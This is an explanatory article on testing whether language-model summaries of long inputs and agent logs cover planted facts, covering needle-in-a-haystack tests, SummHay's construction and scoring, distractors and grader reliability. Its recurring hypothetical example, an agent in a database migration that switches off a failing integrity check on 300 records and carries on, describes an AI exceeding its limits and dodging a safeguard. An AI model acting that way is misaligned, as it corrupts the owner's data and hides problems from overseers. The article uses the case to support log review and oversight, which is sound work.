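# Testing whether summaries of long inputs cover key events wherever they occur

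## Why summaries of long records are tested with planted facts

A planted-fact test measures what a language model leaves out when it summarizes a long text. Testers insert a few facts, instructions or errors at chosen places in the text, ask the model for a summary, and count how many appear in it. They use the method on collections of documents and on the logs AI agents produce while working on a task.

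Suppose a company has an AI agent move its customer database to a new system overnight. The job takes six hours and a hundred steps. At step 52, an automatic check finds that 300 records do not match their originals, and the agent switches the check off and carries on. In the morning the new system works, and the manager reads a one-page summary written by a language model. It lists the tables that moved, the tests that passed and the time the job ended. Everything in the summary is true, but it leaves out the mismatched records and the fact that the agent switched off the check.

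The manager cannot discover this omission by reading the summary, because the summary of a run in which nothing went wrong could read exactly the same. She could check a false sentence against the log at the step it describes, but an omission gives her no place to look. To be sure that nothing is missing, she would have to go through all hundred steps and decide whether each belonged in the summary, which is the work she had hoped to avoid. The harm may also spread beyond step 52, since an early mistake in a long run can affect the later steps that build on it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a study of 2,518 agent runs of up to 200 steps, starts from this premise.

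### Tokens, context windows and compaction

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can handle at once, and the context is whatever is in it, such as instructions, documents and earlier messages. In 2023, the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had a window of about 4,000 tokens. The largest windows now hold millions of tokens.

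In its 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, Anthropic defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop." The model chooses an action, such as a search or a command. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before choosing again. The step-by-step record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and tool outputs, is the agent's trajectory, which researchers also call a log or transcript.

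Every step adds text, so a long run eventually fills the context window. Agents often handle this with compaction, in which a model summarizes the context and the run continues from the summary in a fresh window. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and resumes with the summary plus the five files it opened most recently. The agent then depends on a summary, as the manager does. If compaction happens at step 60 and the summary omits the disabled check, the agent finishes the migration with nothing in its context about the 300 records. Anthropic's engineers warn that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later, and they advise developers to tune the summarizing prompt for completeness first and then to cut what isn't needed. Agents also pass summaries to each other. A lead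 agent may give part of a job to sub-agents, and a sub-agent that has used tens of thousands of tokens often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

### Logs that outgrow their reviewers

A hundred-step log is short by current standards. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examined a single run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to investigate a machine-learning question and write a paper about it. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, or nearly ten million words. The lead agent produced 580 outputs, received 57 messages from a human operator, went through 8 compactions and launched 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the tokens. Reviewers of such runs face hundreds or thousands of pages, and Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot grow in step with the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models. In *From Scores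 to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the speaker called the transcripts "too large for consistent expert review".

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reviewers need to study an agent's logs as well as its results. They define log analysis as the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced during a test. A pass or fail mark leaves out most of this information. For example, an agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of the code.

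Their worked example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Language models read the logs against a written rubric, and the researchers then checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found errors in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks, including nine whose official answer contradicted the airline's policy. After they dropped the faulty tasks, the average chance that an agent would solve a task in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Final scores alone could not have revealed these errors. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, likewise describe logs as a source of intermediate decisions and tool results that final outputs often lack, but they caution that even a detailed log may not contain sufficient evidence.

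Since people cannot read these logs in full, researchers have models read them first. In the method from the ICML keynote, Automated Information Triage, experts first set success criteria and milestones. Scanning software and model judges then pick out the key decision points and write an account of the run, with links to the source. The Transect software can use a model to label each of the lead agent's outputs by type of activity.

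Only two of the 580 outputs got the label for forming hypotheses, but Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the activity never took place. The model gives each output one main label, so it can miss activity spread thinly across many outputs. In five rounds of labeling, the model gave 81.7% of the outputs the same label every time, which measures its consistency but not whether the labels are right. Like the manager with her one page, a reviewer who relies on these labels needs somebody to measure what has been left out.

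### Finding one sentence in a long text

In late 2023, Greg Kamradt ran a well-known early test of long inputs that required much less of the model than writing a summary. He hid one sentence in a long text and asked a model to retrieve it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, the text consisted of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and the sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. A second copy of GPT-4 graded the answers. People now call this the needle-in-a-haystack test, and the haystack is the long input containing the planted item.

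Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, describe the design. He tested GPT-4 Turbo at 15 text lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, placing the planted sentence at 15 depths in each. Recall began to fall in long texts (above 73,000 tokens, according to The Decoder) when the sentence was between 10% and 50% of the way through. The model found a sentence at the very beginning at every length. With Claude 2.1, tested at 35 lengths and 35 depths, recall fell as the text grew.

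A few months earlier, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had reported a related weakness, using 2,655 queries that people had typed into Google. The researchers gave the models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages with each query, exactly one of which contained the answer, and moved that passage from the front of the input towards the back. Accuracy was often highest with the passage at either end and lower in between, much like the U-shaped curve psychologists find when people recall a list. The effect became known by the paper's title. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and at its worst the model scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

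Both findings describe models that have since been replaced. By March 2024, Claude 3 Opus retrieved the needle 99.4% of the time on average and 98.3% of the time in texts of 200,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*. One of its answers included a comment that the needle, a claim about pizza toppings, looked as if somebody had inserted it. Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Summary of a Haystack* that several leading models had near-perfect scores and that the test was too simple to tell them apart.

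Models also have less trouble with the middle of the input now. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, note that later studies did not consistently reproduce the effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment in English with 20 documents per question. Scores at the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Position made almost no difference for models that reason at length before they answer.

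Recent models still have some trouble with long inputs. The database company Chroma tested 18 models for *Context Rot* (2025) and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested nine recent models on school mathematics problems placed at different points in an 8,000-token input. Kimi k2.5 solved 40% of the problems in the middle. When the researchers left the problem there and added a copy at the end, all nine models scored within four percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. So the models could do the mathematics, but some did worse because of where the problem was placed.

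### What a summary demands beyond that

All these tests include a task or a question that tells the model what to look for. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much this can help. They gave models a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. When the question came only after the list, the accuracy of the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% at the worst position, but when the question came both before and after the list, the model made no mistakes. The same change helped little with the Wikipedia passages. A request to summarize a log doesn't specify which facts to look for, so the model has to judge the importance of every passage. Length is a poor guide to importance, since the disabled check may take up two lines of the migration log while the successful copying fills pages.

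This also limits how Kirgis and colleagues defend model judges against the objection that a judge reading million-token logs is expensive and needs evaluation itself. They answer that looking for a specific behavior in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that the log has to pass through the judge only a few times. That is a fair answer for a judge with a rubric, but it does not cover a summarizer that has to work out for itself which behavior is worth mentioning.

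A needle sits in one place, so a model can stop searching once it finds it, but much of what belongs in a summary is scattered. Three brief timeouts at steps 20, 48 and 77 may each mean nothing but together point to a failing server. A complaint that recurs in twenty of a hundred customer interviews should get one line in the summary, citing all twenty interviews. Laban and colleagues therefore built SummHay, their planted test for summaries, around statements that recur in several documents. The page limit makes the task harder, since each item included pushes another out. It also keeps comparisons fair, because a longer summary covers more.

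Researchers have traditionally judged a summary by how much it overlaps with a reference summary they consider good. Laban and colleagues point out that good reference summaries are prohibitively expensive for very long inputs, and that automatic measures of overlap are weak even on shorter texts. In one study they cite, the best measure had a correlation of only 0.37 with human judgments. The person writing the reference also has to read the whole input first, which brings back the manager's problem.

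### Plant, place, summarize, score

Planting avoids that cost, because the testers know part of the contents without reading the rest. The migration log can serve as an example.

Testers take the log of an uneventful hundred-step run and plant three events in it. At step 8, the user tells the agent to leave the billing table alone. At step 52, the agent disables the check on 300 records, and at step 93, a backup stops halfway. The testers record these step numbers, then ask a model for a one-page summary of the log, wording the request as a manager would and not hinting that any step is special. A grader, either a person or another language model, looks for the three events in the summary. Coverage is the share of expected items that the summary reports, so a summary that mentions the billing table and the backup but leaves out the check scores two out of three. If the summary cites step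 numbers, the grader can also compare them with the testers' notes.

The grader compares three known sentences with a one-page summary and never reads the log, so grading takes the same work for a hundred steps as for ten thousand. The score covers only the planted events, and it applies to real runs only to the extent that those events resemble real ones. If a summary omits the check, the model may have overlooked it because it was in the middle of the log, or noticed it but judged it too minor to include. Testers can find out which by swapping the positions of the check and the billing instruction in many logs and requesting new summaries. If the check is omitted as often at step 8 as at step 52, its position is not the cause.

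## Building a long input whose contents are known

Planting three events in a migration log takes a few edits. A typical haystack in SummHay, by Laban and colleagues, has about 100 documents and 62 planted facts, called insights, each of which appears in at least five documents. That makes more than 300 mentions to keep track of, so the researchers had language models write the entire haystack around the insights.

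### From a topic to a hundred documents

The process starts with a topic, such as three students discussing how to prepare for an exam. A model proposes subtopics, such as study techniques and managing stress. Subtopics must not overlap, and each must be broad enough for at least three separate insights. The researchers aimed for ten subtopics per haystack and roughly five to ten insights per subtopic.

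An insight has to be specific, which in practice means mentioning a number, a date or a named thing. It also has to be independent of the other insights and belong to only one subtopic. For example, one insight about stress is that a student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning. A vaguer statement, such as that students look for ways to relax, would be a poor test because a model could guess it from the question without reading the input.

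A model then writes the documents one at a time. For each document, the researchers draw a random set of insights from different subtopics and instruct the model to include all of them in about 750 words, or 1,000 tokens. They built five haystacks of conversations and five of news articles, averaging 93,000 tokens each. For the news haystacks, they gave the model existing news articles as a source of ideas.

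Finally, a model turns each subtopic into a question, such as "What do the students discuss regarding stress management?" The ten haystacks have 9.2 subtopics on average, which gives 92 tasks of one question each. The system under test has to answer the question in bullet points that cite documents by number. Unlike the manager's request, the question names a subject, but the system still has to work out which statements about that subject recur.

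### The table behind the test

Because the researchers choose the insights for each document before a model writes it, they end up with a table of insights against documents. This is part of the table for the exam haystack, with five insights about stress and six of the documents:

| Insight | Doc. 8 | Doc. 11 | Doc. 46 | Doc. 54 | Doc. 79 | Doc. 91 | All source documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
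| 10 minutes of deep breathing before bed | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 |
| A 30-minute walk each afternoon | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes | 11, 20, 48, 54, 80, 91 |
| A 5-minute break after 25 minutes of study (the Pomodoro technique) | yes | – | – | – | yes | – | 8, 32, 37, 48, 79, 83, 95 |
| 15 minutes with the app Calm each morning | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 |
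| Writing down three positive affirmations a day | – | – | – | yes | – | – | 13, 27, 37, 54, 68, 83 |

The rows give the correct answer to the question about stress, and the last column gives the correct citations. Only 19 documents contain any of these five insights. Most of the other documents are filler for this question but contain answers to other questions, so one haystack can support about nine tasks.

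The score is reliable only if the table is correct. Laban and colleagues list the sources of the Pomodoro insight twice, with seven documents in one example and five in another, which omits documents 37 and 48. The shorter list may be a simplified illustration. But a summary that cited all seven documents would be perfect by the longer list and have two wrong citations by the shorter one.

### Making the documents match the table

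The insights in the table should not overlap. Suppose it lists a 30-minute afternoon walk under stress and a daily half-hour walk under healthy habits. A summary about stress could mention the walk once and correctly cite documents from both rows, but the grader would reject many of those citations. For news, the researchers have a model remove duplicate subtopics and insights. They then ask it to sort the remaining insights into subtopics, and they drop any that it doesn't return to their original subtopic. For conversations, they compare the subtopics by hand and generate new ones until each seems distinct. When they ask for new insights, they include the existing ones in the prompt and tell the model to avoid them. They found very little overlap when they inspected the results.

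A writing model may also leave out an insight it had to include. The table would then list a source that doesn't contain the insight, and a system would lose marks for correctly not citing that document. In the conversations, a model therefore writes one chapter per insight, and GPT-4o checks whether the chapter covers it. If not, the model tries again, up to ten times. Fewer than 1% of chapters needed five or more attempts.

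A document can also mention an insight it wasn't meant to contain. A model writing about exams could easily bring up the Pomodoro technique unprompted, since it is common advice, and a summary citing that document for it would be correct but lose marks. For news, GPT-4o searches each finished article for insights that don't belong there and rewrites the article without the sentences that contain them. It also adds any missing insights. Each kind of repair can take up to five rounds, after which the remaining discrepancies were mostly paraphrases or partial details. For conversations, Laban and colleagues describe only a check that each chapter contains its own insight, so stray mentions may be more common there.

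GPT-4o both wrote the news articles and checked them, so it could miss the same things twice. Laban and colleagues accept that some errors probably remain and that a perfect score is therefore unlikely. Facts that software can calculate are easier to guarantee. For *SynthDocBench*, Verma, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) generated 200 illustrated reports averaging 51 pages and stored the data behind every chart in a hidden record. Software recomputed the numbers from that record, an automatic filter removed inconsistent items, and reviewers accepted more than 96% of the 100 samples they checked manually. Software can check the values in a bar chart this way, but it cannot confirm by calculation that a conversation mentions deep breathing.

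### Generating the text or inserting into it

Testers who generate an input control all of it, including how often each fact recurs and what surrounds it. They can instead insert items into an existing text, as Greg Kamradt did with his sentence about the sandwich. Insertion takes less work, and most of the text is natural writing. But the testers control only the inserted items and their positions, and they have to find out what else the text contains.

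A model may already know the text. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) used Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a cycle of fiction of about two million tokens, and added invented facts about its characters, which a model can't remember from its training. The text may also already answer the question. Before writing its needles, Chroma searched the haystack for the ten passages closest in meaning to each question and had people read them to make sure that none contained an answer.

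Summaries are also hard to judge when an event is planted in a long novel or a real log. These texts have important events of their own, so a summary may be right to leave out the planted one. In a generated haystack, the researchers decide in advance which specific facts recur, so they have a much firmer basis for calling an omission a mistake.

A planted sentence can also stand out because its subject or style differs from the surrounding text, as the claim about pizza toppings did when Claude 3 Opus remarked on it. Chroma tried to prevent this by identifying a common theme in each haystack and writing eight needles that a classifier assigned to that theme with a probability above 0.9. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) matched form as well as subject. It used 100 lines written for each type of document, such as legal clauses for legal texts and code changes for programming records, with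 the same distribution of lengths as the real lines.

A different solution is to put an insertion in both versions of a text. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models, which score the answers of other models, on long answers containing a false or harmful statement. The researchers added a harmless statement at the same place in the answer that the reward model should prefer, so it could not pick the right answer merely by spotting an addition. Testers could similarly make a second copy of the migration log in which the agent changes a harmless setting at step 52. If summaries mentioned the setting as often as the disabled check, the insertion itself might be attracting attention.

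Generated text has traces too, though they run through the whole document. *ABCD-LINK* (2025) compared synthetic documents with natural ones and found them similar in most respects. The synthetic news articles were slightly more complex and had a more varied vocabulary, while the synthetic reviews, made by the same method, were more complex but had a less varied vocabulary. The synthetic text was also less specific, probably because models tend to make general statements. This could make SummHay easier than it looks, since a detail such as "15 minutes each morning" may stand out among generalities. Generated documents can also be recognized by their uniform length. All 200 reports by Verma and colleagues have between 17,367 and 25,138 words, whereas real collections usually include a few documents far longer than the rest.

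The two methods can also be combined. *Not All Needles Are Found* automatically summarized parts of the Balzac text to fit it into inputs of different lengths, so its haystack was no longer entirely Balzac's prose.

### Choosing the filler

The content of the filler can change the result, though early needle tests treated it as padding. Chroma distinguishes irrelevant text from distractors, which are related to the planted item but don't answer the question. In one test, the needle said that the best writing tip the narrator had received from a college classmate was to write every week. One distractor gave a tip from a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. The drop grew with input length and varied by distractor. Claude models tended to decline to answer when unsure, while GPT models more often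 gave a confident wrong answer.

Chroma also tested whether needles are harder to find when they resemble the surrounding text. It used essays by Paul Graham and a collection of research papers as haystacks, and scored similarity on a scale where 1 is the closest match. In the essays, models did better with needles about research papers (similarity 0.37) than with needles about writing (0.53). In the research papers, the gap in similarity was wider (0.39 against 0.65), but performance hardly differed. Chroma concluded that two subjects were too few to establish a general rule.

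Chroma's most surprising result was that, across the 18 models, performance was better when the filler sentences were shuffled than when they formed a coherent essay. An inserted sentence interrupts the argument of a coherent essay, so one might expect it to be easier to notice there. Chroma didn't explain the result, but it suggests that a test with shuffled filler may underestimate how much a model would miss in a coherent document.

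Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Haystack Engineering*, used search programs to choose their filler. Their benchmark, HaystackCraft, has 500 questions and draws on almost seven million English Wikipedia articles. For each question, the researchers include the articles needed to answer it and fill the remaining space with the articles that a search program ranks highest. Some of the programs match words and others match meaning. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the correct one.

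All 12 models in this experiment did worse as the filler grew to 128,000 tokens. With filler chosen by matching words, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 67.7 without any filler to 30.7, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 76.0 to 67.6. Filler chosen by matching meaning lowered every model's score further at that length, but only by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Using the links between Wikipedia articles to rerank the search results raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 25.1 to 36.2 when the search combined words and meaning, which is the 44% improvement that the paper highlights. The same change raised o4-mini's score by about two points.

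The order of the articles mattered a lot for some models. With 128,000 tokens of word-matched filler, Gemma-3-27B scored 51.7 with the articles in search order and an average of 38.9 in random order. Llama-3.1-70B scored about the same either way. Search order also changes where the needed articles appear, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the filler's arrangement from the effect of the answer's position.

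HaystackCraft includes a test that comes closer to an agent's log, because the model writes part of its own input. In each round, the model reads the articles, summarizes what it has found and rewrites the question, which determines the articles it gets next. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini scored 72.5 after one round and 40.7 when it had to complete three. GPT-5 went from 75.2 to 63.3. In one example, Gemma-3-12B had to name a body of water near the place where John Dury died. It wrote in its summary that he died in Edinburgh, which was his birthplace, and the next question asked about water near Edinburgh. The mistake remained in every later round. An agent's log can contain similar filler, in which the agent repeats its own earlier error as fact.

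### Length or competition

These experiments leave open whether the filler's length or its content hurts performance. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared fillers of the same length. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to recall a river's secret code from one planted sentence. With neutral filler, such as random numbers, its accuracy stayed above 95% at lengths of up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler was made of similar sentences about other secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

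Most of that loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In tests of five small models on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% when no such sentence appeared and between 25% and 52% when at least one did. However, nothing in the text marks the original code as the right one, so a model that finds two codes has no basis for choosing the one the tester wants. The low accuracy therefore reflects the answer key as much as the model. The conflicting sentences are a more extreme version of the stray mentions that Laban and colleagues tried to remove.

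*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with 50 distractors in each input. One decoy that was easily confused with the target cut accuracy by about a third, and two cut it by about two thirds. Codes in the same format but with a clearly different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy.

Length still matters in some settings. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) started with inputs of about 128,000 tokens that mixed hard and random distractors, then shortened them. Performance improved by a similar amount whether the researchers removed hard distractors, random ones or some of each. They concluded that once an input contains a fair number of hard distractors, shortening it helps more than changing the mix.

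The type of unrelated text seems to matter less. *GraphNIAH* (2026) asked models questions about networks of linked items and varied the filler among five types, including essays, computer code and Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 41% and 50% with all of them. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored from 72% with code to 88% with essays, but no two types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

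A distractor in these tests does harm by resembling the answer, whereas a summary may omit a planted item because other events seem more worth including. A realistic migration log would therefore need warnings that the agent resolved, retries that succeeded and other events that look almost as important as the disabled check. It should not contain a second disabled check that the testers don't know about, because their table would then be wrong. Testers can also repeat the experiment with different fillers to see whether the result depends on the filler, as *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* did with solved mathematics problems, unsolved problems and ordinary prose.

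### What SummHay leaves out

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their construction makes the task easier in some ways. They tell each system how many bullet points to write, which keeps summaries at a similar length but also reveals how many insights to find. A manager who asks for a summary of a log doesn't know how many events the summary should mention.

Each insight is also a precise fact that a document either contains or doesn't, whereas real documents often overlap only in part, or disagree. Some students might recommend the Pomodoro technique while others find it useless. A good summary would report both views, but a table with only a yes or a blank in each cell can't record the disagreement.

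Finally, a model writes each document without reference to the others, so no document replies to another, corrects it or follows from it. The researchers can therefore rearrange the documents without making the haystack incoherent, and they do so to test the effect of position. An agent's log can't be rearranged this way, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent switches off a check at step 52, a message at step 100 that all checks have passed is misleading, and a summarizer can only recognize this by connecting the two steps.

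## Scoring a summary for coverage and citation

Testers can use the table of insights and documents to score any summary of the haystack. Laban and colleagues give each summary a coverage score for the insights it reports, a citation score for the sources it names, and a joint score that combines the two. All three run from 0 to 100.

### The three scores

To score coverage, a grader checks each of the question's insights against the summary's bullet points. An insight earns 100 points if a bullet reports it fully, 50 if a bullet reports part of it and 0 if none does. The coverage score is the average over all the insights.

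To score citations, software compares the document numbers in the matching bullet with the table. Precision is the share of the cited documents that contain the insight. Recall is the share of the documents containing the insight that the bullet cites. The score for each insight is their F1, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Suppose an insight appears in six of 100 documents. A bullet that cites all 100 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 6%, so its F1 is 11%. A bullet that cites only one of the six has a precision of 100% but a recall of 17%, so its F1 is 29%. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a study of citations in summaries of several documents, also reports precision and recall together so that no system can score well by citing too many documents.

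A summary's citation score is the average F1 over the insights it reports at least partly, so missed insights don't affect it. For the joint score, software multiplies coverage by F1 for each insight and averages the results over all the insights, counting the missed ones as 0.

Laban and colleagues illustrate the scores with a short summary about exam stress, which they mark against three insights:

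| Insight | Documents that contain it | What the summary reports | Documents it cites | Coverage | Precision | Recall | F1 | Coverage × F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 5-minute break after 25 minutes of study (the Pomodoro technique) | 8, 32, 79, 83, 95 | The technique and its timing | 79, 80 | 100 | 1 of 2 = 50 | 1 of 5 = 20 | 29 | 29 |
| 15 minutes with the app Calm each morning | 11, 30, 46, 53, 79, 80 | The app, but not the 15 minutes each morning | 11, 46, 53, 54, 79 | 50 | 4 of 5 = 80 | 4 of 6 = 67 | 73 | 36.5 |
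| 10 minutes of deep breathing before bed | 8, 32, 46, 53, 69, 91, 95 | Nothing | – | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

The coverage score is (100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 50. The citation score is (29 + 73) ÷ 2 = 51. The joint score is (29 + 36.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 21.8, or 21.6 with unrounded F1 scores. Multiplying the two averages would give 25.5. The joint score is lower because the insight that the summary reports in full has worse citations than the one it reports in part.

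The summary's third bullet point, which recommends a structured schedule of study and breaks, matches none of the three insights, but this does not lower the summary's score. An error in the table does change the score, even though the summary stays the same. If the correct sources of the Pomodoro insight are the seven in Laban and colleagues' longer list, the recall of that bullet falls from 20 to 14 and the joint score from 21.6 to 19.5.

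Coverage and citation scores can rank summaries differently. Laban and colleagues show four more summaries about exam stress, scored against all five insights on the subject. Claude 3 Opus's summary scored 90 for coverage, but it mostly cited only two or three documents for each point, so it scored 33 for citation and its joint score was 32. GPT-4o's scored only 70 for coverage but cited four to eight documents per bullet, which gave it a citation score of 64 and a joint score of 46. GPT-3.5 cited the same three documents after all five of its bullets and got a joint score of 6. A manager who only wants to know what happened would prefer Claude 3 Opus's summary, but she needs the citations too if she intends to check it against the log.

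Citation scores are hard to compare between systems because each system's score covers only the insights it reported. *Attributable by Construction* avoids this in one of its tests by giving every system the same correct statements and asking only for the passages that support them.

Half credit for partial reports also affects the results. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) used SummHay's documents to study invented content in summaries. It needed to mark each insight right or wrong, and counted partial reports as right. This choice made a difference of less than 5% for news articles but about 30% for conversations. *DRBench* (2025), in which an agent searches a simulated company's files for planted insights and writes a report, gives no half credit. One of its insights is that 85% of a grocer's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter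 of 2024. Llama 3.1 405B reported the 85% without the date and scored 0, while GPT-5 included the date and scored 1.

### Why the number of bullet points is fixed

Laban and colleagues tell each system to write as many bullet points as there are insights on the subject, so that none gains coverage by making more points. The instruction worked reasonably well. Systems could still write longer bullets to cover more, and the average bullet ranged from 25.5 words for Cohere's Command R+ to 37.9 for GPT-4 Turbo. However, the correlation between bullet length and coverage score was slightly negative, between −0.12 and −0.18.

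The fixed number also helps a model detect omissions. If it has to write three bullets about the migration log and has found only the billing instruction and the failed backup, one event is still missing.

Belem and colleagues tested models without telling them how many insights to report. They gave five models between 2 and 10 of SummHay's documents at a time and asked for the insights on one subject. As the number of documents grew, the models reported a smaller share of the insights, while the share of their statements that matched no insight hardly changed. The researchers linked the drop to the number of statements the models wrote, which did not grow as fast as the number of insights. So part of the difficulty of summarizing is knowing how much there is to say, and SummHay does not test this because it gives models the number.

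Summary length can even reverse a ranking of models. *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) reused SummHay's documents but scored the summaries with an automatic measure of how much content they share with a reference summary. In its preliminary experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 models wrote short summaries and did worse than open models. In the original test, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was told how many points to make, it had the best joint score. The two measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that neither score should be treated as a general measure of a model's quality.

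If testers don't fix the length, scoring on coverage alone favors long summaries. A "summary" that copies the whole migration log mentions all three planted events and scores 100. To prevent this, the *DRBench* grader reads only the first statements in a report, up to the number of planted insights plus five. The five extra statements leave room for reasonable findings that the testers did not plant, but not for long passages copied from the files. The paper describes this cutoff as somewhat arbitrary and acknowledges that it limits how well the test can measure the full range of useful findings.

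*DRBench* also plants distractors and measures the percentage that a report leaves out. This penalizes indiscriminate copying, but a report can also score well by containing very little. The basic version of the benchmark's own agent, running on GPT-4o, avoided 96% of the distractors but found only 13% of the insights.

### Questions with nothing to find

A coverage score does not measure whether a system invents things. When Laban and colleagues read low-scoring summaries, they found points about other subjects, points too general to be informative (such as that all the participants are polite to each other), and points that no document supported. None of these directly lowers the coverage score, so a test also needs inputs or questions with nothing planted, for which the right answer is that there is nothing to report.

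Belem and colleagues used 250 of their cases to test whether models would write a summary when the documents contained nothing relevant. They replaced the subject of each question with one that fitted the general topic but did not come up in the documents, and they told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in about 79% of the conversation cases, and GPT-4o did so in up to 44% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B did best and gave the right reply in 71% of the news cases. Models were generally more likely to write a summary when there were more documents.

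The paper reports that up to 75% of the content in summaries of conversations was "hallucinated", against up to 45% for news. It counts every statement that matches no insight on the list as hallucinated. The researchers read more than 700 statements themselves and found that most of the errors were vague, repetitive or off the subject. Statements that the documents contradicted or did not support made up at most 9% of any model's errors on news. The automatic method also rejected some correct statements that merged two insights into one. The test with absent subjects is easier to interpret, because any summary is a mistake.

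Testers can add the same control to the migration log by leaving the three events out of some copies. The model summarizes these copies too, and the grader looks for the disabled check in each summary. If the grader finds it, either the summarizer invented the event or the grader misread the summary. Both errors would also inflate the coverage scores of logs that contain the event.

### A grader that never sees the documents

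SummHay's grader receives one insight and the numbered bullet points of one summary. It marks the insight as fully, partly or not covered, and gives the number of any bullet that covers it. Software computes the rest from the table. The grader never reads the haystack, so the order of the documents cannot affect its judgments, as it can when a grader reads the whole source. For the same reason, it cannot check whether a point that matches no insight is true.

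To measure how much people agree on coverage, two of the researchers and two professional annotators independently marked the same 35 summaries against 240 insights. Their coverage scores had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. When they agreed that a summary reported an insight, they chose the same bullet in 95% of cases. Marking one summary took about four minutes.

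The two professionals then marked 200 summaries in 13 hours at $25 an hour. Laban and colleagues compared several models with them on the same summaries:

| Grader | Correlation of coverage scores | Same bullet chosen | Cost for 200 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (compared with each other) | 0.770 | 95.0% | $325 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.751 | 89.3% | $15.10 |
| GPT-4o with nine examples | 0.719 | 89.2% | $26.10 |
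| GPT-4o | 0.716 | 88.9% | $6.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.677 | 87.9% | $23.80 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.498 | 87.7% | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.495 | 86.7% | $1.30 |

The cheapest models picked the right bullet almost as often as the best ones, but were much worse at judging how much of the insight it covered. Laban and colleagues chose GPT-4o, which cost less than a fortieth as much as the professionals. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people slightly more, but it cost twice as much and Google limited how fast they could use it.

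A grader's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be consistently too high. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all gave higher coverage scores than people did, by five to seven points on average. GPT-4o's excess ranged from about one point for summaries by GPT-3.5 to almost ten for its own. The other two graders overscored GPT-4o's summaries just as much, so GPT-4o was not favoring its own summaries.

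A judge that overrates some models' summaries more than others' can still change a ranking. With the whole haystack as input, Claude 3 Opus had a coverage score of 76.2 and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet had 73.6. GPT-4o had overrated Opus's summaries by 5.9 points on average and Sonnet's by 2.7. Subtracting these amounts gives 70.3 for Opus and 70.9 for Sonnet, so the scores don't establish which model covered more.

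*DRBench* checked its grader in a similar way. Four people judged whether 264 statements appeared in the list of planted insights, and the grader agreed with them in 91.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.683. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement, so the 91.3% overstates the grader's reliability.

### How grading mistakes shrink a real difference

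Suppose testers plant the disabled check near the end of 100 migration logs and in the middle of another 100. The check appears in 80 summaries from the first group and 60 from the second, a real difference of 20 points. The grader recognizes 90% of the summaries that mention the check, but also credits 20% of those that don't.

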